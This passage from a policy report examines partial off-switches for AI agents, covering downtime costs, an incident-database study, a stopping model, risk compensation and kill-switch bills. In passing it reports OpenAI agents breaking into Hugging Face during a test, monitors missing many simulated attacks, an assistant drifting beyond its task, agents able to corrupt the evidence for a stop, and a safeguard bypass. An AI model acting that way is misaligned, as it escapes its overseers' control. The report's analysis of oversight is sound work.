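The longer period makes the 6.4% figure more useful for estimating the loss from a stop that lasts weeks. But Italy banned only ChatGPT, and some programmers could still reach it through a foreign connection. They could also use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. The estimate is therefore closer to the effect of losing one AI tool than of losing AI altogether. It also dates from a time when people used chatbots mainly for advice. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 describes a change to 50 million lines of code at the payments company Stripe that took the model a day and would have taken a team more than two months by hand. If a stop had interrupted that job and left it to people, the loss would have been far more than half an hour a day.

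Newer evidence suggests that people have become less willing to work without AI, which makes the loss harder to measure. METR (2026), a research organization that had earlier found that AI slowed experienced programmers by 20%, began a new experiment in August 2025. Many more programmers than before declined to take part because they would have to do some tasks without AI. METR concluded that its data had become an unreliable guide to AI's effect on productivity and probably understated the benefit.

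In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea to work without them for four days and keep a diary. Some put off tasks until the study ended or gave them up, and others accepted lower-quality work. One teacher took so long to find materials that she had to change her schedule or work overtime. Participants also reported understanding their work better, and two found that colleagues helped more than a chatbot did.

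The study had no comparison group and didn't measure output, and six of the ten participants were students. Participants knew they would get their tools back after four days, so they could easily postpone work. One student said she wouldn't have joined if she'd had a coding assignment that week. Both this study and METR's may therefore have missed the people who would lose most from a stop.

### How much downtime is affordable

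AI companies try to keep their best models available more than 99.9% of the time, which allows less than nine hours of downtime a year. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in *One “9” of uptime reliability for dangerously powerful AIs might suffice* that the most dangerous uses of future AI don't need such reliability. Greenblatt estimates that if AI systems doing research took one random day off each week, the work would slow by not much more than a seventh (about 14%). The loss could be somewhat smaller, because people and other tools could do part of the work on those days. By the same reasoning, 10% downtime would reduce productivity by about 10%.

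A company that accepted this loss could stop its AI systems for a few hours or a day to investigate each alarm, even if most alarms were false. It could also run shutdown drills. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that ordinary AI tools may still need to be very reliable where a short interruption blocks a lot of other work.

The estimate is based on reasoning, not measurement, and it depends on the type of work. A research project can usually wait a day, but a fraud check on a card payment can't. The estimate also assumes the days lost are worth no more than average, which may not be true if the stop comes at a busy time.

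Most of the purchasing system's supplier choices can wait, as most research can. With two or three false alarms a year, and two weeks to test and restore the function after each, the function would be off for about five weeks, or 10% of the year. A buyer would do the work in the meantime, so the company would lose the buyer's time and whatever the system would have saved by choosing better than the buyer, rather than a tenth of the function's value.

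Some costs continue after a stop ends. Perez describes the six-month halt to deepwater drilling that the U.S. government ordered after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, permits for deepwater drilling fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An AI provider could similarly lose customers permanently. After Anthropic's withdrawal, Willing quoted an executive who urged companies to spread critical work across several providers.

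### What prevented stops in 1,213 incidents

The largest collection of evidence on why people don't stop harmful AI systems comes from Perez, who studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms and near misses. Perez used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop the method, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. The models recorded what stopped each system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez settled their disagreements under rules fixed in advance and excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, which left 1,213.

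| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company or other private organization withdrew the system | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut the system off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system worked | 32 |
| No stop: one was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| No stop: the technology existed, but the legal or institutional authority to use it or require its use did not | 506 |
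| No stop: the technology did not exist | 126 |

In about 80% of the incidents, nothing stopped the system. Perez found no case in which a stop would have been impossible in principle. When a system could have been stopped but wasn't, it was usually because no one had the authority to stop it. For example, courts in several U.S. states used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants would commit new crimes. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution had the job of reviewing the program and suspending it.

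The pattern reversed for systems that acted with little supervision. When no stop was available for such a system, the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases, and half of those involved vehicles. It was also technical in 80% of the cases involving physical harm.

Perez's main categories don't record cost as a reason, so cost could be behind many of the cases, even though the results seem at first to count against it as the main obstacle. A cheaper stop doesn't help a regulator who has no power to order one, or a passenger in a car whose software can't detect the danger. But someone may have left an available stop unused because it was too expensive, or because they didn't notice the harm. The 126 cases of missing technology could also include some in which a company had decided not to pay for the technology.

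Cost may also explain some of the 506 cases of missing authority. A regulator needs the power to compel a stop mainly when the company running the system refuses to stop it, and the company may refuse because it would lose money. A company that could turn off only the harmful function and keep the rest of its business might do so without an order. The data can't show how often this would have happened.

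The more autonomous a system was, the more likely it was to be stopped. People or institutions stopped 18% of the systems that only produced an output, 23% of those that assisted a human decision, and 32% of those that acted over many steps with little supervision. If the loss of useful work were the main deterrent, one might expect the opposite, since a more autonomous system often does more of the work. But the more autonomous systems may also have been more dangerous or more closely regulated, as self-driving cars are.

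The classifications are uncertain. The two language models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.32 for feasibility. Perez also checked 24 incidents on which the models agreed, mostly difficult ones, and corrected 5. One of the hardest distinctions is between a stop that nobody used and one that didn't exist, and estimates of how often cost was the obstacle depend on it.

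The large share of legal gaps also depends on how Perez classified deepfakes and other AI-generated content. Perez counted the failure to stop their spread as a legal gap because platforms had no duty to remove them. Someone who thought the main problem was detecting them would count many of these cases as technical gaps.

The database also poorly represents the systems for which companies might build partial off-switches. It contains only reported harms, so a company that quietly stops a faulty system in time is unlikely to appear. Perez also didn't count withdrawals that came after the harm was complete. Only about 10% of the incidents involved systems that acted on their own over many steps. Many of those were vehicles or robots, and hardly any were purchasing agents like the manufacturer's.

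### When a stop is within reach

The Piper Alpha disaster is a clear example of cost delaying a stop. On July 6, 1988, an explosion on the North Sea oil platform started a fire that killed 167 people. Two neighboring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, sent oil into a pipeline they shared with Piper Alpha. They kept producing after the explosion, and the pressure in the pipeline helped push oil back toward the fire. Claymore's manager continued production for about an hour while seeking advice from managers onshore.

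Shutting down the neighboring platforms would have been expensive, since restarting one could take days. Cost probably wasn't the only reason for the delay. The crews had lost contact with Piper Alpha and didn't know how badly it was damaged, and their managers may have been unsure whether they should halt production without approval. A cheaper shutdown would have removed one reason to wait, but the managers would still have had to realize that oil from their own platforms was feeding the fire on Piper Alpha.

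Airline pilots often fail to make a much cheaper kind of stop, the go-around. Airlines require pilots to break off an unstable approach, climb and try again. An approach is unstable if, for example, the plane is too fast or too high as it nears the runway. A go-around usually takes a few minutes and uses some extra fuel. Yet Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study which found that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in one.

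These pilots have the means to stop, the authority and an explicit rule, so something else must explain why they continue. Most unstable approaches still end in a safe landing, which may teach pilots that they can ignore the rule. A go-around also has some risks, and a pilot who is busy correcting the approach may not consider whether to continue it. The industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. A purchasing manager could also get used to ignoring a rule for stopping the system if most of its odd choices turned out well.

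People may not use a stop button even when they would lose nothing by pressing it. On February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Perez contrasts this with the risk that someone presses the button needlessly and the sudden stop makes riders fall. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing its escalator buttons for that reason, which made them harder to find in an emergency. The policy lasted until a rider died when clothing caught in an escalator.

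After the death at Davis station, Boston's transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to press the stop buttons. In July 2026 the same escalator trapped another rider, and this time it was stopped within about two minutes.

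## Whether a partial switch makes stopping more likely

The argument for partial off-switches has four steps:

1. Operators put off stopping an AI system they distrust because stopping it is costly.
2. A partial stop costs less than a full stop.
3. A partial stop still removes most of the danger.
4. Operators who have a partial switch will therefore stop sooner, and the system will do less harm.

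Companies that sell such controls already make this argument. In advertising its Agent Kill Switch, MuleSoft claims that operators "hesitate to pull an emergency lever when the signal is ambiguous", and that it makes sense to act early when a false alarm causes a few seconds of downtime instead of a weekend of cleanup. It gives no figures on whether its customers stop their agents sooner. For agents that move money or query patient data, NHIMG's *AI agent governance needs a dimmer switch not a kill switch* similarly argues for reducing access in stages, because an instant shutdown can interrupt a regulated process and leave staff to recover the work by hand.

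### Whether cost is what delays a stop

Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, points out that few other products depended on either system by then, and warns that companies may become less willing to pull a model once many applications rely on it. OpenAI also describes a model that was easy to stop because it was only in limited internal use. Staff saw unwanted behavior that the company's tests had missed, paused access, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring.

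These cases fit the claim that operators stop a system readily when they lose little by stopping, but they don't separate that effect from other reasons for stopping. Tay's fault, for example, was also obvious, because the chatbot posted offensive messages in public.

Operators also fail to stop systems for reasons unrelated to what they would lose by stopping. In many of the incidents that Perez studied, nobody had the authority or the technical means to stop the system. In others, the operator may not have known that anything was wrong. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said that its new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, according to Axios. Without an alert, a partial switch would not have helped during that day. Monitoring can also miss a great deal. Anthropic ran its own monitoring ten times on 40 specially designed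 simulated attacks. It missed the same 20 attacks in all ten runs and caught only 8 every time.

A less disruptive stop should help most when a warning is too weak to justify shutting everything down. One of Perez's scenarios is an assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, so that no single step seems to warrant a stop. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor detected 94.7% of such violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. After such a warning, a manager might not halt all purchasing but might well turn off supplier choice for an afternoon.

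A partial stop loses less ground to rivals than a full one, which should make it easier to accept. But a company that is already behind may refuse to lose even a day, particularly if it competes on the functions it would have to stop. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. They were also more likely to keep choosing it after both sides had done so.

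A company that mistakes the cause of the delay can waste money on a partial switch. If managers leave faulty systems running because they don't notice the faults, the money would do more good spent on monitoring. Thorstad makes a similar argument about the "safety tax", the performance that developers give up to make a system safer. Thorstad argues that developers can give up too much if they misdiagnose why systems resist shutdown.

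### What a partial stop costs

*Deployment Corrections* notes that a full shutdown is more likely than a targeted restriction to break the applications customers have built on a model, and those customers may then move to a competitor. This supports the claim that partial stops cost less, though they can still be expensive.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial stop immediately after the July incident. OpenAI paused its most advanced models in its research clusters, but only for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then decided workload by workload what could resume. In mid-August, many workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and safety research had priority. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards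 had caused "great cost and delays", though that covers rebuilding the environments as well as the pause.

A partial stop might preserve little of an AI system's value if most of that value comes from its judgment. Kolt's list of economically promising uses for agents includes managing a whole sales pipeline, piloting new products and negotiating health insurance plans, all of which involve wide discretion. The manufacturer could have bought conventional software to match invoices. It probably paid for an AI system to choose suppliers and negotiate with them, and the partial switch turns those functions off.

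However, a company can sometimes suspend a valuable function for a short time with little harm. Most supplier choices can wait or go to a human buyer, whereas a week without paying invoices could bring late fees and lost deliveries. This argument weakens the longer the stop lasts, and it fails if the company no longer employs anyone who can choose suppliers.

A partial switch also costs money even when nobody uses it. The company has to separate the functions, keep people in practice and watch for faults. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model usage it monitors.

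### How much of the danger a partial stop removes

A partial stop works well against the fault the purchasing manager suspects, because the system can favor a supplier mainly through its choices, settlements and negotiations. Other faults cause harm through bounded tasks. Suppose a thief gets into the supplier records and replaces one supplier's bank account number. The payment function correctly finds that the invoices match their orders, and pays the thief. Turning off the high-discretion functions would not stop the payments. Knight Capital's losses also came from software that exercised no judgment.

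Harm can also continue outside the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to, since other people and systems may already have acted on the component's output. It notes that the usual case for an off-switch depends on people being able to recognize the danger in time, trace it to parts they can reach, and interrupt those parts without creating a greater hazard. Tracing the danger matters more for a partial stop than for a full one, because a manager who halts everything doesn't need to know which function is at fault.

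A manager who is unsure of the cause can estimate how much harm a partial stop would prevent on average. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the problem is favoritism and a 25% chance that it is stolen account details, and either would do the same amount of harm. If a partial stop prevents 95% of the harm from favoritism and none from the theft, it prevents about 71% on average. The company can raise that figure by protecting the bounded tasks separately, for example by phoning the supplier whenever a bank account changes. But if the manager suspects that the system has obtained credentials nobody knows about, a full stop is better, because the manager can't tell from a list of functions what a partial stop would leave running.

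### A model of when to stop

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how these objections affect the decision. Let p be the probability that the system has a serious fault, and H the harm the fault will do if the system keeps running. A full stop causes a loss of C and prevents all of that harm. A partial stop causes a loss of c and prevents a share r of the harm.

If a fault has probability p and would cause harm H, the expected loss from continuing is pH. A full stop causes a loss of C whether or not there is a fault. A partial stop causes a smaller loss, c, and prevents a share r of the expected harm, so its expected loss is c + (1 − r)pH.

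Comparing these losses gives the stopping thresholds, the probabilities above which the operator should change course. A partial stop is better than continuing when p > c/(rH), and a full stop is better than a partial one when p > (C − c)/((1 − r)H). Without a partial switch, a full stop is better than continuing when p > C/H.

Suppose that H = 100, C = 10, c = 2 and r = 0.8, in thousands of dollars where the quantity is money.

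| Probability of a serious fault | Loss from continuing | Loss from a partial stop | Loss from a full stop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2.2 | 10 | Continue |
| 5% | 5 | 3 | 10 | Partial stop |
| 20% | 20 | 6 | 10 | Partial stop |
| 50% | 50 | 12 | 10 | Full stop |

An operator with only a full switch should use it when the probability of a fault reaches 10%. If the operator also has a partial switch, they should use that at 2.5%. Acting earlier, on weaker evidence, is the benefit claimed for partial switches. However, the operator should then wait until the probability reaches 40% before making a full stop.

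The partial stop is worth having only if its cost, as a share of the full stop's cost, is smaller than the share of the harm it prevents (c < rC). Suppose most of the system's value lies in its judgment, so that c rises to 7, and much of the harm comes through bounded tasks, so that r falls to 0.6. The partial stop then costs 70% as much as the full one but prevents only 60% of the harm. It doesn't beat continuing until the probability reaches about 11.7%, and by then a full stop is better than either, so the partial stop is never the best choice.

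The model treats the fault as all or nothing and the decision as final, but a real operator could start with a partial stop and use the time to investigate. It also assumes that the operator can estimate p and r, which may be the hardest part.

### Partial stops that replace full ones

Waiting longer before a full stop can be reasonable. At a probability of 20%, the partial stop in the first example has an expected loss of 6, compared with 10 for a full stop. Waiting becomes a mistake if the operator overestimates how much protection the partial stop provides. At 35%, an operator who believes that r is 0.8 expects to lose 9 from a partial stop and prefers it to a full one, but if r is actually 0.3, the expected loss is 26.5.

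Another problem arises when much of the harm falls on other people. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competing AI laboratories, treats this as one of three parts of the incentive to race, along with impatience for future gains and competition with rivals. The same problem can also distort the choice between a partial and a full stop.

Suppose the operator in the first example bears all of the loss from a stop but only a fifth of the harm from a fault, and so loses 20 from a fault instead of 100. If a full switch were the only option, the operator would keep the system running until the probability of a fault reached 50%, but would use a partial switch at 12.5%. At a probability of 30%, having the partial switch therefore reduces the expected loss to society, including the operator, from 30 to 8.

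But this operator never chooses a full stop, because the formula gives a threshold of 200%, above any possible probability. Even if the fault is certain, the operator loses only 6 from a partial stop (2 from the stop itself and 4 from its one-fifth share of the remaining harm), compared with 10 from a full stop. People outside the company bear the other 16 of that harm, so society loses 22. Without the partial switch, the operator would have made a full stop, and society would have lost 10.

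In this example, the switch helps when the evidence of a fault is moderate and does harm when it is strong. Society gains 22 from the switch each time an operator faces a 30% probability of a fault and loses 12 each time the fault is certain. The certain cases would have to be nearly twice as common as the moderate ones for the switch to do more harm than good.

Larger harms make the problem worse. If H were 1,000 and the operator still bore a fifth of it, the operator would choose a partial stop over a full one at any probability between 5% and 20%. Just below 20%, society's expected loss would be about 42 instead of 10. Making the operator liable for more of the harm would reduce this gap, though a company can't pay more than it owns.

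A partial stop can also replace a full one by relieving the pressure to act. Once the company announces a restriction, customers may stop complaining and managers may turn to other work.

### Taking more risks because a switch exists

Even if operators use a partial switch well, having one may encourage them to give AI systems more to do. MuleSoft presents this as an advantage on its page for the Agent Kill Switch, promising that teams "commit more to production when the downside is bounded" and that the discussion will move from whether to deploy agents to how fast. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) likewise suggests that people who deploy AI might adjust their use of it to how safe it has become.

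In the first example, at a 5% probability of a fault, the partial switch cuts the expected loss from 5 to 3. A company that responded by giving the system two-thirds more decisions to make would raise the expected loss back to 5. It would get more work done for the same risk. That may be a fair exchange if the company bears the risk itself, but not if suppliers and customers bear most of it.

Injury researchers call this kind of response risk compensation. In a lecture reviewing the field, Hedlund describes it as the theory that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea well known in 1975 by arguing that U.S. car safety standards had achieved nothing overall because people drove more aggressively in safer cars. According to *Give PrEP a chance*, a commentary on HIV prevention, later work showed that Peltzman's results were wrong. Under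 a stronger theory, risk homeostasis, people try to keep the risk they perceive at a preferred level, so they take more risks whenever they feel safer.

Several studies have found that safety equipment can lead people to take more risks. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) gave laboratory tests to participants wearing an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks, even though the tests involved no danger that a helmet could protect against. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* describes a Dutch experiment in which drivers who normally refused to wear seat belts wore them at the researchers' request. They then drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later.

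*Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) covers all 2.6 million private cars in Israel's 2018 records except a few rare models. Car models with systems that warn of a collision or a drift out of lane had about 11 to 14% more speeding tickets than comparable models. Once the researchers accounted for parking tickets, a sign of how prone drivers were to break rules, the association appeared only among the drivers most prone to violations. The data can't show that the warnings caused the speeding, since people who buy such cars may differ from other drivers. If companies respond to a partial switch in a similar way, it would do the least good at those that already take the most risks.

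Other evidence suggests that compensation is small or absent. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of earlier analyses, describes one in which adjusting for possible risk compensation barely changed the estimate of a helmet's protective effect. Walker reported in 2007 that drivers passed closer to a cyclist who wore a helmet, but *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing* reanalyzed the data and found no such association. Walker was the only cyclist in that study, so neither analysis is strong evidence about cyclists in general.

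Research on face masks is the clearest reason not to rely on laboratory results. Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against risk compensation. People stood closer to someone wearing a mask in 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, but kept the same distance or more in 5 of 6 field experiments. One laboratory study also measured how far apart people normally stood. Participants kept that distance from people with masks and moved farther from people without them, which looks more like caution than recklessness.

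When compensation occurs, it usually cancels only part of the benefit. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* describes it in the rest of its title as "at best partial", and ISHN points out that football players take more risks in protective gear but still suffer far fewer injuries than they would without it. If compensation is only partial, a well-built off-switch would still be worth having.

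How much people compensate for a protection by taking more risks seems to depend partly on whether they notice it. According to *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence*, better brakes encourage people to drive faster, but shatterproof windshields don't. A partial off-switch is more like better brakes, because managers know about it when they decide how much work to give the system. Buyers who know about it may also check the system's choices less carefully.

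The other condition is that people choose the safety measure themselves. COSSA (2023) describes delivery drivers who all met a safety goal. Those who had chosen the goal themselves also began to use their turn signals and seat belts more. If this carries over, a company that decides for itself to build a partial switch may become more careful in other ways, while one that installs it to satisfy a regulator may not. But companies, unlike drivers, often set explicit risk budgets. Regardless of how anyone feels about safety, a security department that approves agents up to a fixed expected loss will approve more of them when a switch lowers the estimated loss from each one.

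The worst case is a switch that changes people's behavior but doesn't work. Perez cites a study that reviewed 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that the policies made the use of algorithms seem legitimate by relying on checks that people can't perform. An untested off-switch could have the same effect.

*AI Safety* (2024) takes this worry furthest, using the example of a climber who is bound to fall eventually. Giving her chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher before she falls, and the fall is worse. Likewise, if an AI system keeps growing more powerful, is certain to fail at some point, and will do more damage the more powerful it is when it fails, then a measure that only delays the first failure increases the harm.

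Chalk does not soften a climber's fall, whereas a partial stop is supposed to reduce the damage from a failure. The argument also assumes that the failure is certain, but a company that learns from small failures may prevent the large one. The argument is stronger if years of successful partial stops persuade a company to adopt a much more powerful system whose failures the same switch can't contain.

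### Escalation and time limits

A company can make it harder for a partial stop to replace a full one by deciding in advance when to escalate. OpenAI now applies a related rule to its research. When monitoring detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so they should pause even if they are unsure. Axios reports that the company eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

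The purchasing system could have a similar rule for moving from a partial stop to a full one. Suppose the harm and the costs in the first example build up evenly over ten weeks, and a partial stop becomes a full one after two weeks unless staff clear the system. If the fault is certain, society loses 12.4: 0.4 from two weeks of the partial stop, 4 from the harm that gets past it, and 8 from eight weeks of the full stop. That is far less than the 22 it would lose if the partial stop lasted all ten weeks, and not much more than the 10 it would lose from an immediate full stop.

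But the rule can also discourage operators from using the partial switch. If staff can always clear a sound system within two weeks, the operator who bears a fifth of the harm loses only 0.4 from a false alarm, and will begin a partial stop when the probability of a fault is about 4%. If staff can never clear one in time, every partial stop becomes a full one, and the operator waits until the probability is about 44%, almost as long as with no partial switch. Automatic escalation therefore needs a quick and reliable way to clear a system. Otherwise it removes the reason for having the partial switch, which is that a false alarm causes only a small loss.

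The company can also widen the stop before the deadline if evidence suggests that the partial stop is removing less of the danger than the manager assumed. The manufacturer's staged breaker already does this if unexplained payments continue. The purchasing system should also stop completely if it tries to get around a revoked permission, or if a bounded task starts to fail its checks.

The effect of a time limit depends on what happens when it runs out. Under the U.S. Clean Air Act, as Perez explains, the environmental regulator can issue its own emergency order for up to 60 days when going to court is impracticable. The expiry date protects companies from a stop that nobody ever reviews. But if nobody acted before a partial stop of an AI system expired, the suspect functions would come back on. It is safer to make the company choose between a full stop and a documented return to normal,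 and to allow an extension only if someone signs for it and gives a reason.

Some systems shouldn't escalate to a full stop, because stopping them would endanger people. Perez argues that the law has to weigh both the risk of stopping too much and the risk of stopping too little. A hospital that has turned off an AI system's treatment recommendations might still need it to pass on laboratory results. At the deadline, the hospital could bring in more staff to check those results by hand and delay a full stop until they could take over.

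Escalation rules don't prevent a company from giving the system more to do, so the company also needs a limit on its exposure. The manufacturer could bar the system from making more or larger decisions until a drill had shown how much of the loss from a simulated fault the partial stop prevents. If the stop prevented 30% of the losses instead of the expected 80%, the manufacturer would reduce the system's authority.

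Regulators who require partial switches would also have to decide which companies to cover. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general AI system, a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use, and a regulator that can set a minimum safety standard for either or both. In this model, weak regulation can backfire, while suitable standards for both companies lead to better safety and performance than regulating only one or neither. A partial-switch rule that covered only the manufacturer could have a similar weakness, because the developer might sell the manufacturer a purchasing agent that does everything in one long conversation under a single set of credentials. The manufacturer would then be legally required to build a switch for functions it couldn't separate.

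## Who may order a partial stop

So far the purchasing manager has decided everything about the switch. But the clerk sees disputed invoices first, the model's provider can shut down the whole system from outside the company, and a regulator may want to step in if the same model favors one supplier at many companies. A rule on partial stops has to settle who may stop which function, what evidence they need, who confirms that the stop worked, and who may restart the function.

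### Perez's four dimensions

Perez analyzes rules for stopping a technology along four dimensions. Technical affordances are the ways someone can stop it, including where, how quickly and with what side effects. Interruption authority covers who may stop it, under what conditions and against whose objection. Epistemic triggers are the signals or evidence that justify a stop. Epistemic standing determines whose knowledge counts when someone starts, confirms or contests a stop.

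Anyone may press the button that stops an escalator. A trapped rider is reason enough, and recognizing one takes no expertise. In the dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had the technical means to cut off access, but Perez describes disagreement about who could order it, what would justify it and what expertise that judgment required, and especially about who should have the last word on the model's safety.

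The manufacturer could give different people authority over different functions, allowing more people to stop a function if a mistaken stop would do less harm. Turning off dispute settlement takes up some of a clerk's time, so the clerk could do it without asking anyone. Stopping all payments could hold up deliveries, so the company might reserve that decision for the manager and a deputy who covers nights and holidays.

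It is harder to decide who should have standing to order a stop. A supplier that keeps losing orders may be the only one to suspect that its bids were better, but it also gains if the system stops. The company could check past bids when a supplier complains, but let only its own staff order a stop. Perez also warns that an agent can corrupt the evidence used to decide on a stop, which is another reason to keep records outside the agent's reach.

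Perez includes the conditions for reopening among the things a rule has to set, but doesn't make restarting a separate dimension. Fewer people should be able to restart a function than to stop it. Stopping supplier choice needlessly takes up a buyer's time, whereas restarting it too early brings back the fault. A manager whose bonus depends on savings might also restart it too early, so the manufacturer could require a second signature from someone in finance who has seen the reset test results.

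### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23, 2026. Under the text that Lieu's office published, dated July 13, the bill would apply to companies that offer AI systems to others, for example through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year. It would cover only systems that took more than $100 million in computing power to develop. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

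The Secretary would have to require these companies to maintain four abilities: stopping inference (running the model to produce output), ending users' access, suspending an account, user or use pattern, and shutting the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider, but would not have to require, other measures, including slowing a system (throttling), disabling or restricting one capability, and moving work to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), lists throttling among the required abilities, but the bill's published text lists it only as a measure to consider.

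In an emergency, once the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, he or she could order the company to take action proportionate to it, which could mean disabling a single capability. But if the rules had never required the company to build a way to disable one capability alone, it might have to stop more of the system to comply.

Some kinds of covered incident have a high threshold, such as at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage from unintended conduct. Others have no threshold, including any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, that could cover a purchasing agent that favors one supplier. The requirement that the order be proportionate would be the main protection against an excessive response.

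Even then, the order would go to the provider, and only the manufacturer can revoke the three high-discretion permissions while leaving the others in place. The bill wouldn't cover the manufacturer, because it doesn't offer the model to anyone else. The Secretary could order the provider to suspend the manufacturer's account, but that would also stop invoice reading.

The bill's sponsors say it addresses the problems behind the Fable 5 order and the July attack on Hugging Face, but neither event clearly fits the bill's definition of a covered incident. The definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents began their attack during an internal test. The Secretary could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agents reached the open internet. In the Fable 5 case, researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards, but a bypass by people counts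 as a covered incident only if it leads to one of the listed harms or behaviors.

A company that ignored an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. If its system earned $100 million a day, a full stop would cost five times the maximum fine, so the fine alone might not be enough to make the company comply, though the government could also go to court. Stopping only a function that brought in a tenth of the revenue would cost $10 million a day, half the maximum fine.

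Under the bill, the company would have to preserve the model's weights (its trained parameters) and operating data, notify affected operators and users, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The Secretary would then verify this through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.

The rules on restarting are much less detailed. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't respond within five days, the request fails. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. These procedures let a company argue that the order was wrong, but not that it has since fixed the fault. A company that fixed its system on the tenth day would have missed the deadline for reconsideration, and the bill sets no test that the company could pass to get the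 order lifted.

Rep. Ted Lieu said in an article on his office's website that the bill as written also would not affect open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines. If the manufacturer used such a model, that company might be the only party able to stop it.

Congress had not passed the bill by late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks before the newly elected Congress takes over. If it does not pass by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

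### Other proposals in Congress and California

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would let the companies that develop advanced AI decide whether to use a kill switch. Kennedy tried to speed the bill through the Senate on September 16, 2026, but Senator Rand Paul objected, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay.

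Paul's objection is strongest against a rule that requires only a full stop. With a partial switch, a hospital could turn off a system's treatment recommendations while the system kept checking prescriptions against a published list of dangerous drug combinations. But the hospital would still have to pay to build and test the switch.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that there was no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill, Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, or Senator Josh Hawley's separate safety bill. Representative Kean has also introduced kill-switch legislation in the House. Feldgoise and colleagues group Kean's legislation with proposals for switches that could interrupt a system's operation or restrict the activities contributing to an incident, so their definition of a kill switch allows a partial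 stop.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom returned to the idea in an executive order on September 18, 2026 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order asked for recommendations, including on how companies and the state could make sure that someone can shut down a dangerous model, but it didn't give anyone the power to order a stop.

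The recommendations, which appeared two months later in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would require companies to have verified plans for containing and shutting down a dangerous model. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency if a company refused to act, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on shutdown authority.

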